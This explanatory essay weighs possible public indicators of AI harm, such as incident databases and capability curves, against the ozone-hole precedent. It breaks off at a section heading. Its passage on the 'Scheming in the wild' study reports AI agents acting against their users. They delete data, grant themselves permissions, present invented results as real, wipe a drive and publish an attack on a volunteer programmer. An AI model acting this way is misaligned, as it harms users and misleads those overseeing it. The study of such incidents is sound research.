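# Public indicators of AI harm and risk to show beside AI capability curves

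## What capability curves leave out, and what the ozone hole shows about a good warning signal

Public indicators of AI harm and risk are figures, grades and symbols that let people outside the field judge how much damage AI systems are doing, or how close they may be to doing it. Other fields have long had such indicators. Road safety has deaths per mile driven, and economic policy has the unemployment rate. AI has few, and probably none that most people could name. It has capability curves instead, which chart what AI systems can do over time. These have risen so steeply since 2025 that many people treat them as the whole subject.

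Five public signals of harm, danger or lack of protection could be shown beside the capability curves. Several organisations keep databases of AI incidents, events in which an AI system caused or nearly caused real-world harm. Developers and outside testers publish results of tests for dangerous capabilities. Developers also sometimes declare that a model has reached a higher safety level. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, now cites AI among its reasons for the clock's setting.

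The ozone hole is the obvious precedent for a public indicator of AI risk. In the second half of the 1980s, readings from an instrument in Antarctica became a picture that people with no interest in chemistry recognised, and governments agreed to restrict the chemicals responsible. The picture's influence on that agreement is harder to establish than the popular story suggests, and this affects what we can expect an AI indicator to achieve.

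### Two capability curves

The best-known capability curve comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit research institute, which plots the "time horizon" of AI models against their release dates. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the institute first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks as quickly as they can. For most tasks, the geometric mean of their successful times gives the task's length. An AI agent then makes six separate attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can take the form

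p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log h − log t)])

Here t is the time a human expert needs for the task, p(t) is the chance that the agent succeeds, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p(t) is one half, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, March 2025) introduced the measure. It put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a little under an hour and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The newer figures rest on new, harder tasks because the old ones had become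 too easy. Since May 2026, METR had warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

People often misread the plot, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can work alone for 27 hours, since agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. It also does not mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task of that length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had inconsistent results on the rest. The tasks are also mostly software work with clear results that a computer can check, and METR compares the horizon with what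 could be done by a new hire or freelancer who lacks an experienced employee's knowledge of the project.

The other widely cited curve is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI, a research group, combines scores from 41 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one number. Few models have been run on every benchmark, so Epoch uses the ones they share to compare models and infer how hard each benchmark is. Good scores on harder benchmarks count for more. Epoch likens the index to an IQ test. A value means nothing by itself, and Epoch chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would score 130 and GPT-5 would score 150. In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch put Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, at 174.

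When Epoch launched the index, a gain of five points matched roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, the 24 points between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 would mean nearly five doublings, from a little over two hours to more than 60 hours. The longest horizon METR reported in November was 27 hours. These figures don't contradict each other, because the two organisations use different tests, but nobody should convert one curve into the other.

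The direction and pace of METR's curve are more certain than its exact heights. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworks METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Equal multiples on the curve are also not equally hard to achieve. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputes the horizons of 26 AI systems and finds that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, arguing that every available scale measures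 something related to capability rather than capability itself.

High scores also carry over unevenly to ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Newsroom America reported that METR's staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and found none of the designs useful.

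The METR chart has become famous despite these reservations. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described the technology world as eagerly awaiting each update. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes a Google DeepMind engineer who said the benchmark first introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. AI therefore already has an image of its abilities that spreads easily, at least among people who work near the technology.

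### From ability to damage

Neither curve measures harm to people. Several things have to happen before a model's ability hurts someone. Somebody needs access to the model, through a public app, a paid interface or a copy of the trained model. That person, or the model acting as an agent, has to use the ability in a way that could hurt someone. Safeguards, such as filters that refuse dangerous requests, have to fail or be missing. Finally, the attempt has to do damage, which depends on the victim's defences as well as the attacker's skill. For example, a stolen password is much less useful to a thief if the bank requires a second proof of identity.

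Anthropic currently offers the same underlying model as two products, Fable and Mythos, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to all users and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for security or biomedical research must apply through a verification programme. The two products would share a single point on a chart of underlying ability, but the danger from each depends on who can use it and what its safeguards block. If criminals stole a verified organisation's login to Mythos, the danger would rise without any change to the chart.

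Harm can also grow without any gain in capability. A model no more capable than last year's may harm more people because far more people now ask it for medical or financial advice.

An indicator's place along this chain largely determines how early it can warn. A leading indicator moves before the harm occurs and a lagging one moves after it. Results of dangerous-capability tests give the most notice because they measure ability, the first link. A safety-level declaration concerns both ability and safeguards, since the developer announces that a model has reached, or may have reached, a dangerous level of ability, or that stronger protections now apply. The AI Safety Index also concerns safeguards, but its graders assess a company's practices as a whole, and their grades are a leading indicator only if better practices mean less harm later. Incident counts come from the end of the chain and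 lag, though near misses are a partial exception because they can precede a worse event of the same kind. The Doomsday Clock does not fit any single link. The people who set it judge how close the world is to catastrophe, so they mean it as a leading indicator, although much of what they weigh has already happened.

A test result gives people time to act, but the harm may never follow, and the public may stop listening after several such warnings. A count of injuries is hard to dispute, but it comes too late for the people injured. That delay is tolerable for common harms, such as fraud or bad medical advice, because the count can still guide the next year's rules. It is not tolerable for a harm on the scale of an engineered epidemic, because the count would record nothing until the disaster had happened.

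### The ozone hole as a measurement

A layer of ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the ultraviolet sunlight that burns skin and causes skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, would drift up to the stratosphere, break apart and release chlorine that destroys ozone. For the next ten years this was mainly a forecast of gradual loss.

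In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that a far larger loss had already happened. Staff at the Survey's Halley station had measured the ozone overhead since the 1950s with a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the strength of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one much more than the other, so the ratio between them shows how much ozone the light has passed through. The readings for October, during the Antarctic spring, had fallen from around 300 Dobson units to about 200 by 1984.

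Dobson units measure how thick a layer all the ozone in a column of air would form if it were brought down to the ground and held at 0 °C and sea-level pressure. One unit is a hundredth of a millimetre, so 300 units, close to the world average, would make a layer three millimetres thick. NASA, the US space agency, draws the edge of the hole at 220 units because observers had found no lower values over Antarctica before 1979. The "hole" is therefore a region where ozone is below a fixed threshold, and anyone with the data can compute its area for a given day and compare it with the same day in another year.

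A NASA satellite, Nimbus 7, had also recorded the losses. The agency's software had flagged the very low readings as possible errors, and its scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared. Their confirmation mattered because it came from a different instrument, run by a different country, and covered the whole continent, whereas the Halley readings came from a single point. NASA used the satellite data to make false-colour maps, in which a computer assigns a colour to each range of values. The version most people have seen shows a patch of blue and purple over Antarctica.

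The ozone hole showed a loss of protection. Skin cancers would have made a poor signal because they take decades to appear and have other causes, and tonnes of CFCs sold would have meant little to anyone outside the industry. The hole appeared after the CFCs were sold but before most of the illness they would have caused, so governments could respond to an observed fact while there was still time to prevent most of that illness. The corresponding signal for AI would probably be evidence that a safeguard has weakened or failed, seen before injuries mount up.

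### Why the picture caught on, and what it achieved

In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture* (2000), the sociologist Sheldon Ungar tries to explain why the ozone hole stirred the public when global warming, also backed by serious scientific warnings, did not. He assumes that most people know little science and have few reasons to learn more. He argues that ozone overcame this because it came with "bridging metaphors", simple ideas already familiar from popular culture. Science-fiction films and video games had made people familiar with the idea of a shield that protects the planet and a hole that lets deadly rays through. The threat also set off what Ungar calls a "hot crisis", a sense of immediate and concrete risk that extended to everyday matters such as sunbathing. Global warming offered no comparable picture. Vice's *Finding the right metaphor for apocalypse*, which takes up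 Ungar's argument for general readers, criticises the term "climate change" as too broad and dull to work as a story.

*The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (Ungar, 1992) describes how scientists' claims about global warming drew little notice until the summer drought of 1988 frightened people, and how the public became less receptive as concern about the drought faded. If Ungar is right that environmental warnings depend on dramatic events, the ozone hole had a considerable advantage, because it reopened every spring and newspapers could print a new map each time.

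But these are only two cases, and they differ in many ways besides their metaphors. A small number of companies made CFCs, and ordinary people could give them up with little trouble, whereas the entire economy depended on fossil fuels. People may have taken an interest in ozone partly because they thought somebody could fix the problem. Ungar's explanation better explains why people who had never heard of a chlorofluorocarbon could say what was wrong than why governments acted.

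The dates do not fit well with the popular story that the picture led directly to the Montreal Protocol, the September 1987 treaty that limited CFCs. After the 1974 warning, American consumers began to turn away from aerosol sprays, and the United States banned CFCs in most of them in 1978. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the framework for the later treaty, in March 1985, two months before the British paper came out. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025), a report from the environmental policy institute IGSD, charts in particular the impact of the 1974 warning, which included a call for a boycott, and of the treaty's signing in 1987.

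Scientists also had not fully established the cause of the hole when the delegates signed. Research aircraft were still flying through it that month to settle the chemistry. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later wrote that the negotiations had been based on models of global ozone loss, not on the Antarctic findings. In The Conversation's *Ozone hole is both environmental success story and global threat* (2018), Sean Davis, a climate scientist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, says there was less certainty about CFCs at the time than there is about greenhouse gases now.

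Industry had its own reasons to support regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, backed international limits in 1986, and a company that could make substitutes stood to gain from a rule that obliged everyone to buy them. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) draws lessons from ozone for climate policy and puts reliable and profitable substitutes ahead of targets and timetables.

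The effect of the controls themselves is much clearer. UCAR's *Ozone past and future* reports a simulation by Newman and colleagues of a world that never restricted CFCs. In it, two-thirds of the ozone present in 1980 is gone by 2065. The ultraviolet index at noon on a clear midsummer day rises from about 10 to more than 30 over most of the United States, enough to burn skin in five to seven minutes. The chemistry, the substitutes and the treaty deserve the main credit for avoiding that outcome.

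The image probably played a supporting part, though a useful one. The 1987 text only committed its parties to halving their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and in London in 1990 they agreed to end it. By then the maps were famous and scientists had confirmed the cause, so their effects are hard to separate. It seems likely that the image made tighter rules easier to defend at home. It also misled many people, who remembered the hole but linked it to global warming. In *Ozone depletion and global warming*, a 2005 post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, Gavin Schmidt listed confusion between the two problems among the most common mistakes he and his colleagues met.

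### Three tests for a warning signal

Cash and colleagues studied why decision makers use some scientific information and ignore the rest. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), they suggest that efforts to put scientific information to use are more likely to be effective when they raise its salience, credibility and legitimacy together. A companion working paper by Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, defines the terms. Information is salient if it bears on a choice somebody faces and reaches them in time. It is credible if it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. Most people cannot check this themselves, so they judge by who took part and whether the organisation has been right before. Information is legitimate if those concerned regard the process behind it as fair and unbiased.

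On this account, information that is too weak in any one of these qualities is likely to fail, however strong it is in the others. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that were of little interest to the governments it was meant for, and they largely ignored it. The qualities can also conflict. If experts involve politicians to make a study more relevant, outsiders may conclude that politics has biased the science. *Volcano alert level systems* applies the same criteria to the alert levels scientists use to warn of eruptions, so the framework already has a use in public warnings.

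The terms need some adjustment for a signal that the general public should remember, because Cash and colleagues had in mind people with decisions to make, such as farmers and water managers, and most newspaper readers have no decisions to make about AI. Salience here therefore means that people who do not follow the subject notice an indicator, understand it at a glance and remember it. Credibility includes much of what Cash and colleagues call legitimacy. People with different interests should have good reason to believe the indicator, given who produces it and who can influence it. The ozone case adds measurability, which requires a fixed definition and the same recording method each time, so that a change in the figure reflects a real change in what is being measured.

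An indicator is measurable if two teams working separately from its published definition would arrive at the same figure for the same year. The ozone hole meets this test, given the satellite data and the 220-unit line. An indicator is credible if those who stand to lose by a bad figure could not have altered it and accept it. CFC manufacturers had no hand in the readings at Halley, and NASA's satellite agreed with those readings. An indicator is salient if someone with no interest in AI could say, a week after seeing it once, what it was about and which direction is worse. A growing hole in a shield passes easily. METR's time horizon does well on measurability and credibility, with some doubt about its longest tasks, but less well on salience, because even many of those who share the chart misstate what the hours refer to.

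A signal that passes all three can still become less reliable once people start to care about it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down when the authorities try to use it for control. The common form of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Epoch index is vulnerable to this because developers know that customers and investors compare benchmark scores. Epoch AI concedes that developers can tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, so that its score rises more than its general ability does.

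Companies have an incentive to make benchmark scores look high and harm figures look low. Gaming a harm figure is more dangerous than gaming a benchmark, because it makes a company look safer than it is, rather than more capable, and the public relaxes. The ozone hole measurements were unusually hard to game, because manufacturers could improve the October readings only by releasing less of the gas. In AI, much of the evidence is stored on the computers of the companies whose products it concerns, and the public learns of a harm mainly when a company discloses it, a victim goes to court or a journalist finds out.

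## AI incident databases: how events become a count

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects publicly reported harms from AI. It is run by a nonprofit, the Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit a report, and most submissions are news coverage. The database's yearly totals are probably the best-known figures for harm from AI, largely because Stanford University reprints them in its AI Index, an annual statistical report on the field. The AI Index lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%.

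Those two figures could have risen because AI did more damage, but also because journalists wrote more about AI, more people used it, or the database's editors searched harder. Readers who see the figures beside a capability curve may conclude that AI did 50% more damage in a single year. To judge between these explanations, we need to know how an event gets into the database.

### The six filters

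On 30 June 2025 an elderly couple from Kuala Lumpur drove three hours to Kuak Hulu, in the Malaysian state of Perak, to visit a cable car they had seen in a video. The cable car did not exist, and the video was apparently made with AI. The AI Incident Database's *tourists* page lists their trip as a single incident, number 1634, with ten reports filed under it.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. People must be able to detect the harm, and somebody must recognise it as a failure of AI. A record of it must exist and survive. That record must reach a person who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. The Malaysian couple's case passed these filters more easily than most harms do, because the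 couple discovered the problem when they arrived and the story was odd enough to interest the press.

Some events go undetected because the victims never learn that anything happened. *AI Incident Roundup* (Daniel Atherton, 2026), a quarterly summary by an editor of the database, lists an allegation that hiring software from the company Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants for employers. An applicant who gets a low score from such software sees a rejection and has no reason to suspect that software was involved.

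Attribution is harder still. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged the records of three incident databases and looked for the organisation that had provided or deployed the AI system in each case. No organisation was named for 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents of malicious use, such as scams and fake videos. A fraud victim may know that a voice was fake but have no way to find out whose software made it. Attribution errors can also add entries, because the AIID's definition covers alleged harms and requires only that an AI system be implicated. One entry concerns an Amazon delivery van that got stuck on mudflats in Essex after following its GPS, which many people would not call an AI failure.

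The next two filters, recording and disclosure, depend heavily on organisations that have little reason to help. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the documents that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the stock market regulator. The companies had reported only 33 of the incidents, or 1.7%, in those filings. They may have disclosed others in blog posts or press statements, which the comparison did not cover.

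The AIID relies on a fairly small group of people to find incidents. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, 123 named contributors had sent 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most contributors come across an article in their ordinary reading and send it in. Some set up keyword alerts or use translation software to search the foreign press. An editor then decides whether the report describes a discrete event within the database's scope. If it does, the editor either gives it a new incident number or adds it to an existing incident. Because editors group reports by event, ten articles about a cable car counted as one incident instead of ten.

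Losses at the six filters compound. If each one let through half of what reached it, fewer than two harms in a hundred would be counted. Nobody knows the real proportions, which certainly differ by type of harm. Mengesha and colleagues expect the database to catch a chatbot's shocking reply to an American user that spreads on social media and draws a statement from the company. At the other extreme, they imagine a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. Each resident loses a little, none can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone naming the problem.

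So the database is a skewed sample as well as a small one. The skew also changes over time, which can distort the trend. As newspapers assign more reporters to AI and the public learns to suspect it, more events are attributed to AI and disclosed, even if the number of harms stays the same. A constant skew would affect the trend little, because the same share of harms would be missing every year.

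### Three dates for one event

The cable car incident happened in June 2025, but the editors numbered it more than a year later. Delays of this length are common. Allmendinger and colleagues compared the date under which a database lists an incident with the date the harm began. Where both dates were available, the listed date was a median of 117 days later. The gap was five days or less for a quarter of these incidents and at least 485 days for another quarter. The day an editor creates the entry is a third date, which can be much later still.

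The AIID's growth looks steep if we go by the third date. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2025) listed incidents 1153 to 1253 for August to October 2025, a total of 101 new entries. The roundups of February and May 2026 covered 108 and 109 entries for the next two three-month periods. The count then rose to 148 for May to July. By mid-November the front page of the AI Incident Database showed Incident 1828, so the editors had issued up to 210 more numbers in about three and a half months, or around 60 a month, compared with 36 a month from February to April.

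These figures count the entries that editors added in a given period, whenever the events happened. Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, fewer than 60 concern events that the database dates to those months, and more than 50 concern events before 2026. The older events include a wrongful arrest in June 2021, in which Maryland police allegedly relied on a facial-recognition lead, and a stroke during sinus surgery in May 2023, which the patient blames partly on an AI-enabled navigation system. Editors add some events much sooner. Incident 1828 concerns AI agents that tried to break into Epoch AI's website in late October 2026, during another company's safety test, and it was in the database by mid-November. Epoch had described the attack on its own website, which removed most of the filters between the event and the database.

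The AI Index avoids part of this problem by assigning incidents to the year in which they happened, but its totals for past years keep changing. Its 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. A year later, it reported 233 incidents for 2024 and called this a 56% increase, which implies that the 2023 total had grown to about 149. Comparing the two totals as first published gives an increase of 89%. That comparison counts both years after the same delay, but it also treats any extra effort by the editors as extra harm.

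The figure of 362 for 2025 is already out of date for the same reason. Between May and July 2026, after the latest AI Index came out, the editors added about 40 entries dated 2025. These alone would raise the year's total to around 400.

### The Kosovo cluster

Fifteen of the 148 entries from those three months concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Most describe AI-generated videos or images of politicians around the time of its elections. Some appear to show leaders quarrelling or crowds of voters arriving at airports from abroad. A reader who sorted the new entries by country might conclude that Kosovo had an unusually large number of political fakes.

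This cluster of incidents may reflect more frequent harm, but the entries cannot establish that. Atherton explains that reports about the election led him to look more closely at the local press and then work backwards in time, collecting incidents that foreign media had ignored. The cluster is therefore partly a product of his search. He warns readers not to treat it, or the clusters of robotaxi and older chatbot incidents in the same batch, as a measure of how often harm occurred.

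The search also changed the trend in Atherton's category for political influence operations, which grew from 16 entries in February to April to 25 in May to July. Kosovo accounts for 14 of the 25, and without them the category would have shrunk to 11. A chart of AI-related political manipulation would therefore have risen or fallen depending on which country's newspapers one editor chose to read. The earlier quarter is also an unreliable baseline, because Atherton spent part of it searching news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe and found a series of fake medical advertisements from Croatia and Bulgaria, many of them from 2024.

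The search recovered events that the English-language record would have missed, and these are useful to historians and regulators. The problem arises only when someone plots the entries over time, because better collection and worse harm both raise the count, and the plot alone can't distinguish between them.

### A monitor with ten times as many entries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) automates most of the process. Its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses a commercial service that groups news articles about the same event. Language models then classify each group as describing an incident, a hazard or neither. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 14,530 entries in the monitor and 1,460 in the AIID. By mid-September, the OECD's total was about 17,048.

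Part of the tenfold gap comes from different definitions. The OECD counts as a hazard any event in which AI could plausibly lead to harm, even if it has harmed nobody. For example, its monitor classed an article about the possible misuse of AI for espionage and cyberattacks as a hazard, with the AI-written reason that the harms were plausible but had not yet occurred. The AIID accepts near misses but would not normally assign an incident number to a general warning. Hazards made up 5,312 of the monitor's 14,530 entries in the spring, and leaving them out reduces the gap from about ten times to a little over six.

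Duplication accounts for more of it. The monitor processes news in a rolling four-day window, so a later article about the same event may start a new entry. News about a serious harm rarely stops after four days. A death may lead to a lawsuit months later, then a settlement, then a magazine feature on similar deaths, and each can be counted as another incident. The models also let through articles about general patterns rather than particular events.

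Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for cases in the United States in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed general articles and duplicates, only one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

Deaths linked to chatbots attract far more follow-up coverage than most harms, so the rest of the OECD's monitor is probably less repetitive. Allmendinger and colleagues used language models to screen the monitor's entries for actual harm and to merge duplicates, both within the monitor and with two hand-edited databases, the AIID and the AIAAIC Repository. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016, of which 2,872 came from the hand-edited databases and 6,129 from the OECD alone. The total depends on how well the models recognised the same event in two records, but it suggests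 that the automated monitor finds many real incidents that the hand-edited databases miss.

The two sources therefore have different weaknesses. The AIID misses events because its contributors have limited time, and its count follows their interests. The OECD's software processes news the same way every day, which makes its series more consistent, but it counts something between events and news stories. The OECD notes that incidents seem to be getting more media attention lately but have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both can be true if overall AI coverage has grown even faster, and neither shows whether harm to people has increased.

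### Incidents that never make the news

Both databases start from news reports, so they can miss failures that aren't newsworthy. For example, if an AI assistant deletes the wrong files and then falsely reports that all is well, the programmer using it loses a day and perhaps complains online. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) set out to collect such complaints. They looked for "scheming", which they define as covertly pursuing goals that the system's users or developers do not share, and for related behaviour such as ignoring a direct instruction.

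The researchers searched X, the social network, for posts that mentioned AI, included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation, and contained either a term for this kind of behaviour or a shocked reaction. The search returned about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. A cheap language model discarded those with no clear connection to the subject, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the screenshots and scored each post from 0 to 9 for the strength of its evidence. The researchers instructed it to treat unclear cases as ordinary errors. After removing duplicates, they counted 698 separate incidents in the 895 posts that scored five or more.

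Most of the incidents were minor. Agents deleted data, gave themselves permissions nobody had granted, or presented invented results as real. Three-quarters of the incidents scored five, the lowest passing mark. Only one reached eight, and none reached nine. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic case and acknowledge that incompetence may explain the most damaging episodes better than any hidden aim.

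The monthly number rose from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end, a factor of 4.9. Posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7, and general complaints about AI by 1.3, so it is less likely that the increase came simply from people posting more about AI. Other explanations remain possible. Several companies released more capable agents during those months and many more people began to use them, so the number of failures could have multiplied even if a given agent misbehaved no more often. Users may also have learned what sort of screenshot gets attention.

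As the funnel predicts, the AIID had recorded only a small fraction of these incidents, and the ones it did record tend to be the most dramatic. In one, the study's highest-scoring case, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In another, an agent deleted an entire drive when its user had asked it to clear a cache.

Searching social media doesn't rely on journalists to report incidents, but it has a different bias. People who post on X about AI are disproportionately programmers and enthusiasts, while a nurse or a benefits clerk who sees an AI system go wrong may have no screenshot and may work for an employer who forbids posting about it. Screenshots are also easy to fake. The search covered only one type of behaviour, so every other type of harm would need new search terms and new checks against human judges.

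### One entry, many victims

Even if the filters were perfect and the editors recorded every event, the total would be hard to interpret because an entry has no fixed size. Incident 1824 in the AI Incident Database concerns a romance scam in Taiwan. Prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people, alleging that the group had used voice-changing software to defraud more than 20,000 victims of at least NT$900 million (about US$28 million) in an operation that began in 2022. The database counts this as one incident, the same as a graduation ceremony in Arizona where an AI system skipped some students' names and misread others.

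The mismatch between harm and incident count is even larger for Grok, the chatbot built into X. Around New Year 2026, users had it alter photographs of women and children to undress them or put them in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. The AIID gives separate incident numbers to narrower events involving Grok. Atherton lists one for sexualised images of a woman whose killing in Minneapolis had been in the news, and his later roundup lists another for requests to uncover the faces of women and children in published court files on Jeffrey Epstein. Because the database records discrete events, abuse on this scale adds a handful of entries at most, while a single pupil making one fake nude of a classmate adds one.

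Counting victims or harmful acts instead of entries can let a few entries dominate the total. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for self-harm cases and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold rise. When they had a language model estimate how many instances of harm each entry described, the total rose at least 5,000-fold, from two in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Two of the 12 entries produced nearly all of that increase. One drew on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters across several platforms.

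Sorting entries by severity is a more modest step. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to classify AIID entries by type of risk and severity of harm. This at least separates a misread name from a death. However, the tool can only classify incidents that reached the database, and a chart of severe incidents still counts a fraud with 20,000 victims as one incident.

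### The raw count against the three tests

The raw count does worst on measurability. The AIID has a written definition, numbers its entries in sequence and lets anyone download them, so two people can agree on what the database contains. But two teams separately using that definition to count the incidents of 2025 would not reach similar totals, as the gap between the AIID's and the OECD's counts shows. The staff at Halley pointed the same instrument at the sky each season whether or not anyone expected a change, whereas the AIID's count rises when its editors search harder in areas that have caught their attention.

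The count is more credible than its critics might expect, because AI companies do not produce it and cannot edit it. Each entry links to published reports that a sceptic can read, and the editors use "reportedly" and "allegedly" in the titles. They are also open about the database's limits. Atherton calls the entries a snapshot of the public record that catches only a fraction of what goes unreported. The database is still useful because news remains one of the best public sources available. Companies seldom volunteer their failures, and where the law requires them to report serious incidents to an authority, the public usually does not see the reports. Journalists can interview victims, obtain court papers and name products.

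Mengesha and colleagues, one of whom works for the nonprofit behind the AIID, add that underreporting is so severe that even a database with some double counting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right for scams and for discrimination by software, where most victims never appear in the press. The assumption is less safe for heavily covered harms, as the 85 entries that became four cases show. The lower bound can also rise because people search more thoroughly, so a rise does not prove that the true figure is increasing. A fall would be even less reliable as evidence of a change in harm, since companies can hold the count down by keeping quiet.

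As for salience, everybody understands that more incidents are worse, but the count has no obvious scale. Few people could say whether 362 incidents in a year is many. For a technology with billions of users, it may sound reassuringly small, even though the filters are a large part of why it is low. Dividing by the amount of use would give the count a scale, if someone can estimate both incidents and use. Individual entries are much easier to remember than the total, and one might become a public signal by itself, but the story of the couple who drove three hours to a cable car that was not there would be just as memorable if no database had counted it.

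## Turning incident counts into rates of harm

Road-safety officials don't judge a country's roads by the number of crashes alone, because crashes go up when people drive more. They also divide by the miles driven. The same division would make AI incident counts more informative, but those counts depend on a further quantity, the share of harms that anybody records. Roughly,

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × share of harms recorded

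Exposure is the amount of AI use in which the harm could occur, such as conversations held or miles driven. The equation is approximate because databases also contain duplicates, and some entries cover thousands of victims.

Here are some invented numbers for a chatbot that gives medical advice:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10 million | 40 million |
| Harms per million uses | 100 | 50 |
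| Total harms | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share recorded | 2% | 3% |
| Recorded incidents | 20 | 60 |

Suppose the number of reported incidents involving a chatbot rises from 20 to 60. This could happen even if each use became half as dangerous, provided that use grew fourfold and the share of harms that journalists reported rose by half (4 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 3). It could also happen if use and press coverage stayed the same and each use became three times as dangerous. Readers cannot tell from the count alone whether the chatbot has become safer or more dangerous.

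Dividing the incident count by exposure gives harm per exposure multiplied by the share of harm recorded, so the rate would fall if newspapers covered AI less. To isolate harm per exposure, an analyst needs either an estimate of total harm that does not depend on press coverage or a good reason to think that coverage has been steady.

### Narrowing the question

Mengesha and colleagues have developed a method for turning public incident data into rates of harm. The analyst writes a "monitoring question" about a specific harm, rather than AI harm in general, with four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. One example is how many incidents involving injury or property damage autonomous vehicles have per million miles on American public roads in a calendar year. Analysts can reasonably measure the same harm in several ways, such as by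 counting victims, conversations or systems, so the method requires them to state their choice.

The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. At the top tier, an authoritative source, such as a register of crash reports, gives the figure directly. At the second, the analyst combines partial sources, such as surveys, web traffic and company statements, and uses incident databases only as a lower bound. Where no usable data exist, experts suggest a plausible range. If they cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of a hundred, the analyst gives no estimate.

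Comparing the two periods gives one of four trajectories. When exposure is growing, the harm is "escalating" if harm per exposure is growing and "mitigating" if it is shrinking. When exposure is shrinking, the harm is "concentrating" if harm per exposure is growing and "receding" if it is shrinking. If the evidence cannot establish either direction, the harm is "unclassifiable". These labels describe direction, not size, so a mitigating harm can be very large and still growing in total.

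Mengesha and colleagues also allow for errors in the estimates. The analyst gives each estimate an uncertainty factor, where a factor of two means a 95% chance that the true value lies between half and double the estimate. A computer draws many random values from these ranges, classifies each draw, and calculates how much weight each trajectory receives. It treats changes of less than about 5% as flat and moves additional weight to "unclassifiable" when the draws differ in direction.

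### Chatbots and self-harm

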